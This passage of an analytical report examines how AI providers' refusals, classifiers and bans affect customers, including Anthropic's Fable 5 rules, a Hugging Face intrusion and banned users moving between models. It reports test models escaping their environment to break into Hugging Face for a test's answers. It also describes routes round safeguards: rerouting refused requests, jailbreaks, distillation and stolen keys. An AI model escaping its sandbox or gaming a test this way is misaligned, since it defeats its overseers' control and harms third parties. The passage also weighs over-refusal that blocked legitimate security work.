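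Anthropic's total revenue shows no sign that many customers left either. The Financial Times, quoted by Willison, reported that its annualised revenue was $65 billion in July, up from $47 billion in May. OpenAI's annualised revenue also rose, by 35% in the quarter to date, to more than $40 billion. When spending on AI grows this fast, a provider's revenue can reach a record even if some customers leave because of its rules.

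### Reasons to avoid Fable other than refusals

Kharazian attributes Fable's low use to its price, which was about twice that of GPT-5.6 Sol, and concludes that for many businesses Fable's better performance was not worth the difference. This explanation is convincing, since customers pay the higher price on every request but encounter a classifier on only a few. But the comparison with Sol doesn't prove it, because the two models also differed in their safeguards and usage limits.

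The 30-day data rule deterred some customers whether or not the model refused their requests. Anthropic said in June that the rule "carries real costs for us with customers". One day after the launch, the headline of Awesome Capital's *MSFT Curbs Internal Claude Fable Use on Data Retention* (2026) reported that Microsoft had limited its employees' use of the model because of the rule. An investment blog's headline is weak evidence about Microsoft, but the worry was widespread. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* warned business buyers that data kept for safety monitoring might also become visible to governments. That risk could rule out Fable 5 for a law firm or a hospital even if the model never refused a request.

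The suspension gave buyers another reason for caution. A company that had built a product on Fable 5 in its first three days would have had to replace the model over a weekend. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, advised companies to consider export controls when they buy AI, according to *Quantitative Analysis*. A cautious company might add a second supplier and keep its best work away from Fable even if it didn't object to any of Anthropic's rules.

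Customers who moved to another leading company would have faced similar restrictions. Axios reported that OpenAI also reserved unrestricted access to its most cyber-capable models for vetted researchers and partners. Security teams had stronger reasons than most customers to look beyond the leading companies, and the AI company Hugging Face turned to a Chinese open-weight model during a cyberattack. For ordinary programmers, the rules for Claude and Codex differed less than the complaints about Fable might suggest.

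### Did commercial pressure loosen the safeguards?

On July 24, less than seven weeks after Fable's launch, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, which removed or reduced many of the features customers had complained about. In September it released Fable 5.1, a stronger version of Fable that also relaxed several rules.

| | Fable 5 at launch | Opus 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price per million tokens (input / output) | $10 / $50 | $5 / $25 | $10 / $50, with a discount on repeated input |
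| Data retention | 30 days | No 30-day rule | No retention for eligible businesses |
| Finding flaws in source code | Blocked | Allowed | Allowed |
| Writing exploits | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| Biology questions | Almost all blocked | Allowed | Everyday questions allowed, research blocked |

"Blocked" here includes requests that an older or less capable Claude model answers instead. According to Handy AI, Anthropic expected Opus 5's cyber classifiers to intervene about 85% less often than Fable 5's.

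In Ramp's second breakdown, Opus 5 accounted for 3.5% of July's spending on Anthropic in only eight days, a daily rate about 1.7 times Fable's average for the month. But it was also new, half the price, and free of the 30-day rule, so its popularity doesn't show how much customers valued having fewer refusals.

Anthropic had a safety reason to give Opus 5 looser rules. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes the model as no more capable overall than Fable 5. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that Anthropic deliberately left cybersecurity tasks out of the model's training and considered it less dangerous in biology. Opus 5 outscored Fable 5 by 61 to 60 on a general index of ability, so a customer could get a model about as good for most work with fewer refusals. A provider that trains a model to be weak in dangerous subjects can rely less on classifiers and give customers less reason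 to leave.

The same explanation doesn't work for Fable 5.1, which had looser rules on cyber tasks than Fable 5 despite being better at them. Anthropic began allowing the model to search for software vulnerabilities, and said Claude Code users would see about 60% fewer interventions from its cyber safeguards. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* presents the changes as a response to "feedback we've received from customers on price, data retention, and safeguards". Anthropic also says it worked with more than 100 customers to develop its new data system, in which businesses keep the records in their own cloud accounts. These statements are good evidence that customers influenced the rules.

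Customers had limited influence. Anthropic had promised to reduce false alarms on the day it launched Fable 5, before it could have lost any customers over them, and some of the improvement came from more accurate classifiers rather than a change in what it allowed. In August it rewrote the biology classifier's instructions and retrained it, which cut biology fallbacks by about 85%, but it kept blocking virology, toxicology and molecular design, for which professional researchers would need trusted access. When the US government demanded tighter cyber safeguards in June, Anthropic added them even though they would annoy programmers, its most important customers.

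Commercial pressure therefore probably made Anthropic correct over-refusals sooner and relax its rules on defensive security work. There is little sign that it gave up the restrictions it considered most important, such as those on exploits and dangerous biology.

### Data that would isolate the effect of refusals

The August change to the biology classifier comes closest to a clean test, because Anthropic didn't change Fable 5's price or retention rule at the same time. Anthropic could compare customers who had often triggered the classifier with similar customers who hadn't. If refusals had been keeping the first group away, its use of Fable 5 should have grown faster than the second group's after August 7. Opus 5 would complicate the comparison, since many biology users could have moved to it two weeks earlier.

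An experiment would be more reliable. A provider could apply a new classifier to a random half of its customers for a month and keep the old one for the rest. Both groups would face the same prices, rival launches and news, so any difference in their spending would come from the classifier. The provider would learn how much ordinary business it loses for each additional refusal, but not whether the refused requests went to another company.

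Gateway logs could show whether a customer sent a refused request to another Claude model, sent it to a competitor or dropped it, and whether the customer later moved other work as well. Neither Ramp nor Anthropic can see both a company's refusals and its payments to OpenAI. Matching Ramp's payment records with Anthropic's refusal records, with the customers' permission, would show whether companies that meet more refusals go on to spend more with a competitor.

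## Hugging Face's use of a Chinese open-weight model during a cyberattack

Customers whose requests triggered Fable 5's classifiers could often get an answer from an older Claude model. Hugging Face, which hosts open-weight models and datasets for other developers, had a harder problem in July 2026. An intruder had broken into its systems, and the commercial models its security staff tried first blocked their investigation. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, the Chinese open-weight model that had spread quickly on OpenRouter in June, and ran it on the company's own machines.

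### The intrusion and the investigation

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, describes an attack by an AI agent that took many thousands of separate actions. The agent reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials (passwords and keys that give access to other systems). Hugging Face did not yet know whose agent it was.

On July 21 OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its own models had carried out the attack. It had been testing the full hacking ability of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype, and for that purpose had reduced their refusals and left its usual classifiers off. The models got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face to look for the test's answers. By the time the two companies spoke, Hugging Face had begun containing the intrusion and reconstructing what had happened.

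The intruder entered Hugging Face's main systems on July 11, and the company cut off its access on July 13, according to Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. The intruder left a log of more than 17,000 events. Hugging Face used AI agents to work out from this log what had happened and when, which credentials the intruder had touched, and which activity was a decoy. The company first sent the material to commercial models through their APIs. When the providers' safeguards blocked the requests, it used GLM-5.2 instead.

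AsiaOne's headline *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* (2026) overstates GLM-5.2's role. Hugging Face says that its monitoring system detected the intrusion with the help of AI, and that it used GLM-5.2 to analyse the evidence.

### Which models refused

Hugging Face's first disclosure didn't name the models that had refused. In early reports, Willison guessed that they came from Anthropic and OpenAI, while *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026) referred to one unnamed model from a leading US company.

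Hugging Face followed with a longer report, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on July 27, and later accounts are more specific. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, Tech Trenches' *The Guardrail Is Now Part of the Attack*, and Onyx Digital Intelligence's *When the Defenders Got Locked Out* all name Claude Opus and Claude Fable. Onyx attributes the names to Hugging Face's incident report. All three accounts probably rely on that report, so they don't independently confirm the names, but Hugging Face was in the best position to know.

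Anthropic's models therefore almost certainly refused. There is no comparable evidence that OpenAI's did, although Hugging Face's first disclosure refers to "providers", so a second company's models could have refused too. AsiaOne mentions GPT-5.6 Sol's protections against cyber work only as an example of the general problem.

If the Opus model was Opus 4.8, the usual substitute for Fable 5, switching to another Anthropic model would not have been enough for the investigation. Tech Trenches reports that the two models refused a large part of the forensic work, so they may have done some of it.

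### Whether the switch cost time

Hugging Face says its AI agents did in hours what would usually take days. This compares the agents with human investigators, so it doesn't show that changing models saved time. A commercial model that accepted the logs would have offered the same advantage without the interruption. Instead, according to Tech Trenches, staff had to download a compressed version of GLM-5.2, install it and connect their analysis software to it.

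It is unclear how long this interruption lasted, but it can't have been more than a few days, because Hugging Face detected the intrusion and published its findings in the same week. The interruption probably gave the intruder little extra time. The agents analysed the full log of the intruder's actions, so they must have finished after Hugging Face cut off the intruder's access on July 13. (Tech Trenches dates the containment to July 16, but that was the day of the disclosure.) A missed alarm may have given the intruder more time. Onyx Digital Intelligence notes that Hugging Face's monitoring software recognised the attack but did not wake the staff on call.

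Delay could still do harm after July 13, because a stolen credential works until someone replaces it. Reproducing the intruder's method of decoding data let the investigators find about four times as many leaked secrets as their first automated scan had, according to Tech Trenches. Switching to GLM-5.2 was therefore much better than giving up on AI analysis, though probably somewhat slower than using a commercial model that worked.

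### A routine security review

Hugging Face was submitting real attack code, so a classifier understandably reacted. Andrew Ng, the founder of the education company DeepLearning.AI, was refused help with a more ordinary task. In *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security*, Ng writes that two coding agents, Claude Code with Fable 5 and OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol, declined his security requests. Fable 5's safeguards flagged a request for a security scan of OpenWorker, his team's own project.

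Ng's experience is better evidence than Hugging Face's that the problem extended beyond Anthropic. Anthropic has since allowed such scans in newer models, so Ng's team could probably now get Claude to run one. Nobody was attacking OpenWorker, so a day's delay would have done little damage. But if a team gives up on a review after a refusal, the flaws the review would have caught stay in the program.

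### Why a classifier can't pick out the defender

An investigator has to give the model the intruder's commands, the exploit code, and traces of the channel used to control the compromised machines. An attacker trying to fix a failed exploit might submit the same material and ask the same question about how it works. Only the user's identity and purpose differ, and neither appears in the text.

A classifier can't safely rely on a user's stated purpose, because attackers can lie about it. AsiaOne reports that attackers in recent breaches passed off their work to models as legitimate defense.

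Suppose a provider receives 1,000 identical requests to explain a piece of attack code, 990 from defenders and 10 from attackers. A classifier that uses only the text can't tell them apart, however well it is trained, so the provider must either refuse all 990 defenders or help all 10 attackers. If the provider has already verified the identity of 700 defenders, it can answer them and block the other 300 requests. It would then refuse 290 defenders and help no attackers.

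Real requests vary more than this, and a better classifier can tell many of them apart, such as a request to break into a named company's server and a request to fix a bug. But forensic work mostly involves material that both defenders and attackers use, so better classifiers will probably help incident responders less than ordinary programmers.

### Trusted access

Trusted-access schemes supply the missing information about the customer. Both Anthropic and OpenAI had one for security work before the incident, and Anthropic also ran a more exclusive programme for its strongest models. Tech Trenches describes them:

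| Scheme | Who gets in | What members get |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program | Applicants whom Anthropic has vetted | Security work useful for both attack and defence, which its classifiers otherwise block |
| OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, launched in February 2026 | Defenders whose applications OpenAI accepts | Lighter refusals, and since April a special model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, that can take apart compiled programs |
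| Anthropic's Project Glasswing, opened in April 2026 | A dozen launch partners and more than 40 other organisations | Models in the Mythos class |

Glasswing is the best evidence that vetting can give defenders something valuable. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that Glasswing's members found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Fasano and colleagues work at Anthropic, which has an interest in the programme's success, but members had months to find flaws before attackers could use similarly capable models.

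After the incident, OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to its scheme. The two companies first spoke about the attack on July 20, according to Tech Trenches, and OpenAI announced the admission the next day. This timing is a poor guide to how long ordinary applicants wait, because OpenAI's own models had caused the damage and the story was in the news. OpenAI also encouraged other defenders to apply.

Even a fast approval would come too late for a company that applied during an attack. The intruder was inside Hugging Face's systems for about two and a half days, so a two-day wait would have taken up most of that time. Companies need to apply before an emergency, but those that have never had one are the least likely to think of applying.

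Verification also depends on the customer keeping its account secure, and the Hugging Face intruder was collecting credentials. A thief with a verified company's key could get the lighter safeguards too. Under trusted access, the customer still has to send its logs, and any credentials in them, to the provider, so the evidence doesn't stay private.

### Having a second model ready

Rob T. Lee, a former chief of research at the security training institute SANS who helped write a post-mortem of the incident, concluded that "an exception process is not a fallback; a tested model is." He advises companies to test an open-weight model that is good at security work before they need it. Hugging Face gives the same advice, and *Be Ready Before the Attack* (Boudier, 2026), published within four days of the company's disclosure, explains how to set up such a model.

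The advice makes economic sense even for a company whose requests are rarely refused. The earlier example valued an answer at fifty cents, but an answer can be worth far more in an emergency. Suppose a company has a 5% chance of a serious intrusion each year, each hour of delay would cost it $20,000, and installing a new model during the crisis would take 12 hours. Preparing the model in advance would save $240,000 if the intrusion happened, or $12,000 a year on average, so the company could justify spending up to that much each year on a model it never used for ordinary work.

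A second commercial provider would be easier to add than a self-hosted model, but it might block the same material or suspend the account. Clement Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told Forlini that during an attack a company can't have its tools "getting your account flagged". Running an open-weight model on the company's own hardware avoids both problems, and GLM-5.2's trained refusals evidently did not stop the investigation.

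### What Hugging Face gave up, and what others would

The loss of quality is hard to judge because assessments of GLM-5.2 differ. Z.ai placed the model between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on standard coding tests. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) considered it probably the strongest open-weight model for software and cyber tasks. But GLM-5.2 did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on a software engineering test that CAISI wrote itself so that no model could have seen the answers in training.

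Hugging Face could accept a weaker model because it needed one only for tasks that stronger models wouldn't do, and for which it would otherwise have had no AI answer.

Running the model also takes a lot of hardware. GLM-5.2 has about 753 billion parameters, according to SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026). In the common two-byte format, they fill about 1.5 terabytes of memory. Compressing them to half a byte each cuts this to about 380 gigabytes, but that still requires several data-centre graphics chips, and compression can make the answers slightly worse.

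Hugging Face already had graphics chips and engineers whose job is to run models. Most companies would have to rent the chips, connect the model to their own logs and alarms, and make sure on-call staff can use it. The software around a model greatly affects its results. Tech Trenches cites tests by the security company Semgrep in which the cost of finding each real flaw with the same model ranged from 62 cents to $72.55, depending on that software. Semgrep had a reason to publish the comparison, since its own software was the cheapest of the three set-ups, but that interest probably doesn't explain a hundredfold gap.

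Hugging Face ran Z.ai's model on its own machines, so no attacker data or stolen credentials left its systems. Keeping this data private would have been a good reason to use an open-weight model even if Claude had answered every question.

Tech Trenches guesses that most organisations able to run their own defensive model would qualify for trusted access anyway. If so, the two remedies mostly help the same well-equipped companies, and a small firm with no security staff may have neither during an attack.

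### Weaker safeguards or better access?

David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, concluded that "the guardrails actually impaired defensive security". He saw no reason to restrict American models on tasks that Chinese models perform without difficulty, and argued that doing so only makes the United States less competitive. Delangue wanted all defenders to have powerful models without restrictions, "not just a few selected ones". His company's business depends on open models, and he had already opposed restricting them before the attack. But Lukasz Olejnik, a security researcher at King's College London, also told AsiaOne that defenders are at a disadvantage when rules bind them while attackers have capable models.

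Their argument is strong for the work that Hugging Face needed. Anyone could download GLM-5.2 and have it explain attack code, so Claude's refusal kept very little from attackers and delayed a defender. The argument is weaker for tasks at which the best American models were much better than any free model. The break-in showed how much damage such models can do when their developer reduces their refusals and turns off the classifiers.

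Fewer and fewer tasks require a restricted model. Fasano and colleagues found that by September, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits on its own, and that simple tricks defeated its safeguards in 64–100% of simulated attempts. They warned that this helps attackers, but acknowledged that defenders could use the model too.

Shrenik Kothari, an analyst at the investment bank Robert W. Baird, agreed that American safeguards were creating an opening for competitors, but opposed removing them. He wanted companies to replace uniform refusals with "controlled capability allocation", which in practice means offering more capabilities to verified customers than to unverified ones. Hugging Face's official position was closer to Kothari's than to its chief executive's. The company wrote in its disclosure that the episode was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models", and it shared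 its experience with the providers.

The case for verified access outweighs the case against it when a restricted model can do something dangerous that freely available models can't. A provider gains little by making defenders apply for permission to do work that freely available models can do about as well, which includes much log analysis.

Anthropic has since reduced its blocking for everyone. It probably settled Opus 5's looser rules on security work before Hugging Face's disclosure, since the model came out only eight days later. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that in early tests of Fable 5.2, released in November, the safeguards blocked 55% fewer requests than the previous model's, and that Anthropic says they are just as strong. If so, many of the earlier blocks added nothing to safety.

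AsiaOne reported fears that refusals would drive customers from American companies to their Chinese rivals. Hugging Face moved its blocked work to a Chinese model, but no Chinese company gained a paying API customer because the model was free to download. Hugging Face also kept working with American suppliers. Five days after its disclosure, it had more access to OpenAI's models for security work than before the attack.

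## Customers banned for misuse and where they go next

Hugging Face had a good reason to look for a model that wouldn't refuse. Providers aim many of their rules at fraudsters, spies and other malicious users, and close their accounts when they find them. A ban achieves less if the user can switch to another company's model. The best evidence on this comes from the threat reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish about misuse they detect. The companies tend to pick their most striking cases, so the reports are better evidence of what banned users can do than of what most of them do.

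### How many users the bans reach

The published totals don't show how many people lost access. OpenAI reports in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) that it had disrupted more than 40 networks since February 2024, but a network can be one person or a large organisation. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts it banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. These were only the cases with enough detail to study, and it closed many other accounts.

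The number of accounts a provider closes is a poor measure of how many people it stops, since closing thousands may stop nobody and closing one can end a whole operation. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes one person in Bangladesh who produced fake news through 29 Claude accounts, and a pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts that served a single company, Alibaba.

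### Moving between models

Many banned users didn't need to look for a second model because they already had one. In October 2025 OpenAI said it was increasingly finding malicious users who seemed to use several models. One group used ChatGPT for phishing and malware, and asked it how to automate more of the work with DeepSeek. OpenAI couldn't tell whether the group did so. Anthropic found a network of more than 20 deceptive dating apps. The network used Claude for conversation, another company's model to suggest replies, and a third model for pictures, so losing one provider would mean replacing only part of its system.

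Some customers turned up at a second provider after the first had acted against them. OpenAI disrupted an influence operation in 2024, and in 2025 Anthropic exposed one on Claude that OpenAI linked to the same people. They may have moved because of the ban, or used both models all along. A Russian operation called Stop News returned to ChatGPT after OpenAI exposed it, and used ChatGPT to write prompts for another company's video generator.

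The clearest case of displacement involves biology. In May 2026 Anthropic's classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that could make a virus more dangerous. The request came from a platform that gave life scientists in unsupported countries covert access to Claude. Its developers had already built a fallback that rerouted biology requests to a competitor's model when Claude refused them. Anthropic banned the accounts and warned the other AI companies affected, but the operator returned within days under new identities and then improved the fallback. Ordinary developers use the same technique to recover refused requests, and the operator described it to Claude as a remedy for over-refusal. Anthropic does not claim that the scientists meant harm.

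Z.ai also chose a target by the strength of its safeguards. According to Anthropic, Z.ai's staff tried to extract Fable 5's security skills to train GLM-5.3, but gave up because the safeguards spoiled the results. They switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's best model, specifically because they thought those were less well guarded. Anthropic is describing a competitor and has an interest in showing that its strictest safeguards work, but its account fits the claim that determined users compare providers' restrictions and go where they are weakest.

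### What a provider can't see

A provider that closes an account usually can't tell where the user went next. Even if it finds what the user later made, it may not be able to tell which model they used. In its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), Google Threat Intelligence Group reports finding criminals' code for exploiting a previously unknown software flaw. The group was highly confident that an AI model had helped write the code and doubted that the model was Gemini, but it did not name another model.

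In mid-October 2025, someone linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to plan a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who soon became Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. Two weeks later, the same user asked it to polish a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026). OpenAI learned what happened after the refusal only because the user came back. One account that posted the campaign's cartoons labelled most of them as AI-generated, and they don't seem to have come from OpenAI's models. The campaign therefore probably used an image generator from outside OpenAI, although its planners may have written the plan themselves.

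If OpenAI had banned this user at the first request, it would probably never have known that the campaign went ahead. Most displacement cases in the threat reports similarly involve people who returned to the provider that had stopped them or were caught by a second one. The reports leave out people who successfully moved to a model on their own computers and people who gave up. We therefore can't use the reports to estimate the displaced share, or even to tell whether they overstate or understate it.

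A ban can also come too late. Someone in Mali used Claude to build a national phone surveillance system for the state intelligence service. The finished system ran a local model on the agency's own machines, so Anthropic's ban ended Claude's help with the design but did not stop the system from running.

### The exclusion of Chinese-controlled companies

Anthropic has also shut out customers who had broken no rules. It already refused to sell Claude in China, but Chinese companies could buy access through subsidiaries elsewhere. In September 2025 it excluded every company more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in unsupported regions, wherever the customer operated. It argued that laws there can force companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services.

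Competitors quickly offered these customers an alternative. Z.ai advertised free tokens and a cheap coding subscription to Claude users who moved to GLM. In November TikTok's owner, ByteDance, removed Claude from the international version of its coding tool, Trae. Programmers could keep using Trae with other companies' models, as Windsurf's users had done with their tool when Anthropic cut that company off. These examples show that lawful customers had alternatives, but not how many chose a Chinese model over an American one.

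Some Chinese companies kept using Claude without permission. Between February and September 2026, Anthropic attributed new distillation campaigns to seven Chinese AI developers. It counted more than 151 million exchanges with Alibaba alone from May to July. When it banned Alibaba's main pool of accounts, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool. These developers are unusual customers because they wanted Claude's own answers as training data and couldn't get them from another model. An excluded games company or online shop would have had much less reason to commit fraud to keep using Claude.

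Two of the developers also make it harder to tell where customers went. Anthropic says Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, secretly passed almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude in ten days and presented the answers as Kimi's. DeepSeek did something similar with selected programmers. Someone who had left Claude for a Chinese model could therefore still have been getting Claude's answers, and presumably some of its refusals.

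The exclusion and the ban on sales in China affect much legitimate work. Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 life sciences research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

These users' persistence suggests that they found Claude worth the trouble, even though many open-weight models were available to them. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of Chinese propagandists who likewise used ChatGPT when they could have used Chinese models. OpenAI doesn't know why. Writing short social media posts hardly requires the best model available, so habit or ChatGPT's better English may explain the choice just as well as any general difference in ability.

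### A measure of what a refusal achieves

The value of a refusal depends on how many users move to another model and on how much harm they can do with it:

harm prevented = harm possible with the strict model − displaced share × harm possible with the alternative

Suppose a group of malicious users could do 10 units of harm with the strict provider's model and 4 with the best alternative, and that 80% of the work the provider refuses moves to that alternative. The refusal prevents 10 − 0.8 × 4 = 6.8 units of harm. If a new open-weight model lets them do 9 units of harm instead of 4, the same refusal prevents only 2.8 units, even though the share of work that moves is still 80%.

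| Displaced share | Harm possible with the alternative | Harm prevented, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 6.8 |
| 80% | 9 | 2.8 |
| 40% | 9 | 6.4 |
| 80% | 4.5 | 6.4 |

The last two rows show why the capability gap matters as much as switching costs. Halving the displaced share has the same effect as halving the harm possible with the alternative, because the formula multiplies the two. Even if switching were free and everyone switched, a refusal would still prevent 6 units of harm when the alternative allowed only 4.

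Refusals can remain just as useful when the alternative improves, because the strict provider's model improves too. If its figure rose from 10 to 15 while the alternative's rose from 4 to 9, a refusal would prevent 7.8 units of harm instead of 6.8. A provider that stays well ahead can keep preventing harm for years, even if free models eventually do everything its model does today.

The formula assumes that people who don't switch do no harm, but some will carry on without AI. It also leaves out the harm to legitimate users who are refused, such as Hugging Face's investigators. The result can be negative. Suppose users could do 12 units of harm with an alternative that has no safeguards or monitoring. If 90% of the work moved there, the refusal would increase harm by 0.8 units.

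Three of the cases above, and one more, show how much the terms can vary:

- In the Takaichi campaign, the displaced share was high but the harm was small. The most popular meme that OpenAI found on one art site had 108 views, and the campaign's videos had no more than four views each. The user's own report said that social media companies had removed almost 200 of its accounts within days. ChatGPT's help might not have made much difference.
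- The virus researchers' platform moved refused requests to a competitor's model, so the effect of Claude's refusals depends on how good that model was at biology. Anthropic doesn't say.
- Mali's surveillance system shows a high displaced share after a ban, because the user had already got most of what he or she needed.
- Another researcher, working on bird flu, could get answers on dangerous topics only from Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which were among Anthropic's weakest models. Anthropic judged that they gave mostly clerical help. All the displaced work stayed with the same provider, but the alternative was so much weaker that the safeguards on the better models still achieved a good deal.

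### How large the gap is in security work

The gap between restricted and freely available models has narrowed quickly in cybersecurity. In June 2026 the security companies Graphistry and Semgrep each found that GLM-5.2 performed about as well as leading American models at investigating attacks or finding flaws, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*. But GLM-5.2 did clearly worse than an older Claude model on CAISI's unpublished software test, so the gap depends on the task and may look smaller on public tests.

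GLM-5.3 came closer still, scoring 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known vulnerabilities. That put it ahead of both Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*. It came third behind those two on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a flaw into a working attack. Judging by these results, a refusal to look for flaws prevents little, because an attacker can get equally good help elsewhere. A refusal to write an exploit probably prevents more, though less than it did a year earlier.

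The evidence suggests that a capable model's own safeguards may do little to limit harm once anyone can download it. Fasano and colleagues found weak safeguards in GLM-5.3, and CAISI had found a similar problem in 2025, when DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests after testers applied a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for American models. A security consultant told Axios that criminals on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could get round GLM-5.2's refusals within days of its release.

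Z.ai acknowledged the danger and delayed publishing GLM-5.3's parameters for two weeks while it strengthened the safeguards. At first, it gave access only to selected security partners. It also admitted that it couldn't control what people did with the model after publication. The delay gives defenders some time to fix flaws, but it doesn't change the long-run figure for the alternative.

Test scores may overstate what most criminals can do with either kind of model. Jason Baker of the security firm GuidePoint told Axios that many of the AI-made attacks researchers have found so far aren't very good, because their makers lack the skill to use the models well. If he is right, both harm figures in the formula would be lower for an ordinary criminal than for a state agency, and a refusal would matter most for users skilled enough to exploit the best model's lead.

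### What happened to banned Reddit communities

Researchers can't track where banned AI users go, but they have tracked banned social media users, whose new sites are often public. In *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (2020), Horta Ribeiro and colleagues studied two large Reddit communities, r/The_Donald and r/Incels. After Reddit imposed sanctions on them, both set up their own websites and urged their members to move there.

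The researchers compared activity and content before and after the moves. They used regression discontinuity analysis to check for a sudden jump at the date of each move, which helps separate the move's effect from a gradual trend. They examined each community as a whole and followed individual users, because a community can become more extreme simply by losing its moderate members. They judged toxicity and signs of radicalisation from the wording of posts.

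Both communities shrank, with fewer posts, active users and newcomers on the new sites than on Reddit. But users of The_Donald's new site showed more signs of toxicity and radicalisation than before, a pattern the researchers did not find in the other community. In the formula's terms, the displaced share fell well below 100%, but the harm done by each person who moved may have risen. If half as many people remained and each did twice as much harm, the ban would not have reduced total harm.

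The fall in activity probably overstates what a ban by an AI provider would achieve. A forum is useful only if other people are there, so each member who stays behind makes the new site less attractive to the rest. A fraudster can switch models alone. The Reddit communities also had to build their new sites, while a banned AI customer can choose from dozens of existing models.

The finding on toxicity is harder to apply because people on a forum influence each other, while an AI user working alone has no group to become more extreme with. Still, moving to a model with weaker safeguards could let that user attempt things the first provider had blocked. Toxic language is also a very different harm from a cyberattack, where one skilled person can do more damage than thousands of others. A large fall in the number of malicious users might therefore prevent little harm if the most capable remained.

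### Sharing information and checking identities

Providers can make it harder for banned customers to move to another provider by warning each other. In 2026 OpenAI told Anthropic about someone who had returned to its platform after a ban, and Anthropic then found and closed a Kenyan propaganda operation on Claude. Anthropic also gave other AI companies details of the dating apps and the biology platform. In 2025 Anthropic's published report allowed OpenAI to connect an earlier operation on Claude with people OpenAI had banned the year before.

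Suppose that half of the displaced work in the earlier example goes to other commercial providers, and that warnings let them stop all of it. The displaced share falls from 80% to 40%, and the refusal prevents 6.4 units of harm instead of 2.8, even with a strong alternative. Sharing warnings could achieve no more than this in the example, because the other half goes to open-weight models that users run themselves, with no provider to warn. In practice it would achieve less, since providers can only warn each other about misuse they have detected, and some may ignore the warnings. A legal minimum standard could require those providers to act.

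Sharing warnings also makes mistaken bans more harmful. Latitude's software wrongly banned some AI Dungeon players, who could at least go to another service. If every provider acted automatically on one company's warning, a business banned by mistake could lose access to all the leading models. Providers can limit this risk by treating a warning as a reason to investigate, as Anthropic did in the Kenyan case, and by offering a quick appeal.

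Identity checks are meant to make it harder for banned users to open new accounts. Anthropic can require users to prove who they are when it sees signs of resale or of access from an unsupported country, and it bans those who fail. If the checks work, a returning user needs a new identity as well as a new email address. This adds much more work for someone running thousands of accounts than for an honest customer verifying one.

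But criminals can get around a check by using someone else's access. One political hacker ran a month-long campaign entirely on API keys stolen from Anthropic's customers, so the activity appeared to come from the keys' owners. A separate group tricked people into completing genuine identity checks and then took over their verified sessions on other services. Resellers create a similar problem, because the provider may know who the reseller is but not who sends the requests. Providers therefore need to monitor existing accounts as well as check new ones, but some customers pay for services that keep no record of their requests. The biology platform's users still reached Claude through such services after Anthropic banned the platform's operator.

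Strict checks could also send some lawful customers to open-weight models, especially those who can't risk revealing their identity or their data. Anthropic currently checks accounts that look suspicious, which limits this effect. It is stricter about advanced biology, where it has concluded that trusted access is the only safe way to offer its models' full abilities.

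## Business customers who stayed with a stricter provider

Most business customers never do anything that would get their accounts closed, and they can leave a provider whenever they like. Anthropic's leaders say these customers prefer a careful provider. Daniela Amodei, the company's president, argued at a Wired event in December 2025 that nobody asks for a less safe product. She compared publishing a model's failures to a carmaker publishing its crash test results.

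There is a good case for staying with a stricter provider. A company that offers a model to its customers or uses one in its own systems suffers when the model fails. In Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, the analyst Rolfes warns that failures of AI agents could bring lawsuits, higher security costs and a loss of trust among large companies, and says safety is central to Anthropic's brand. Buyers can't predict a model's behavior by inspecting its parameters, so they may take the developer's public caution as a sign that it is careful in general. A developer that gives up a military contract on principle also shows that it will forgo revenue to keep its word, which may reassure buyers who rely on its promises about data.

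More American businesses in Ramp's spending data now pay Anthropic than any other AI company. This would support the argument about trust only if Anthropic is stricter in ways that businesses notice, and if they stay because of its rules rather than despite them.

### Where Anthropic is stricter

The clearest differences between Anthropic's and OpenAI's rules concern uses that few companies want, so a customer such as an accounting firm could buy from either for years without noticing them. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for all lawful purposes, while OpenAI agreed to similar terms. Anthropic's 2025 usage policy banned sexually explicit content, but OpenAI's Model Spec allowed erotica in some creative contexts.

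The two companies are closer on cybersecurity, as the refusals that Andrew Ng met from both suggest.

Anthropic's models also differ a good deal in strictness, and most of its business customers made little use of Fable 5, so they rarely encountered Anthropic's strictest safeguards. Anthropic's contract terms are stricter than OpenAI's, and for a time its top model was stricter too, but it's less clear that the models most businesses used were stricter than OpenAI's.

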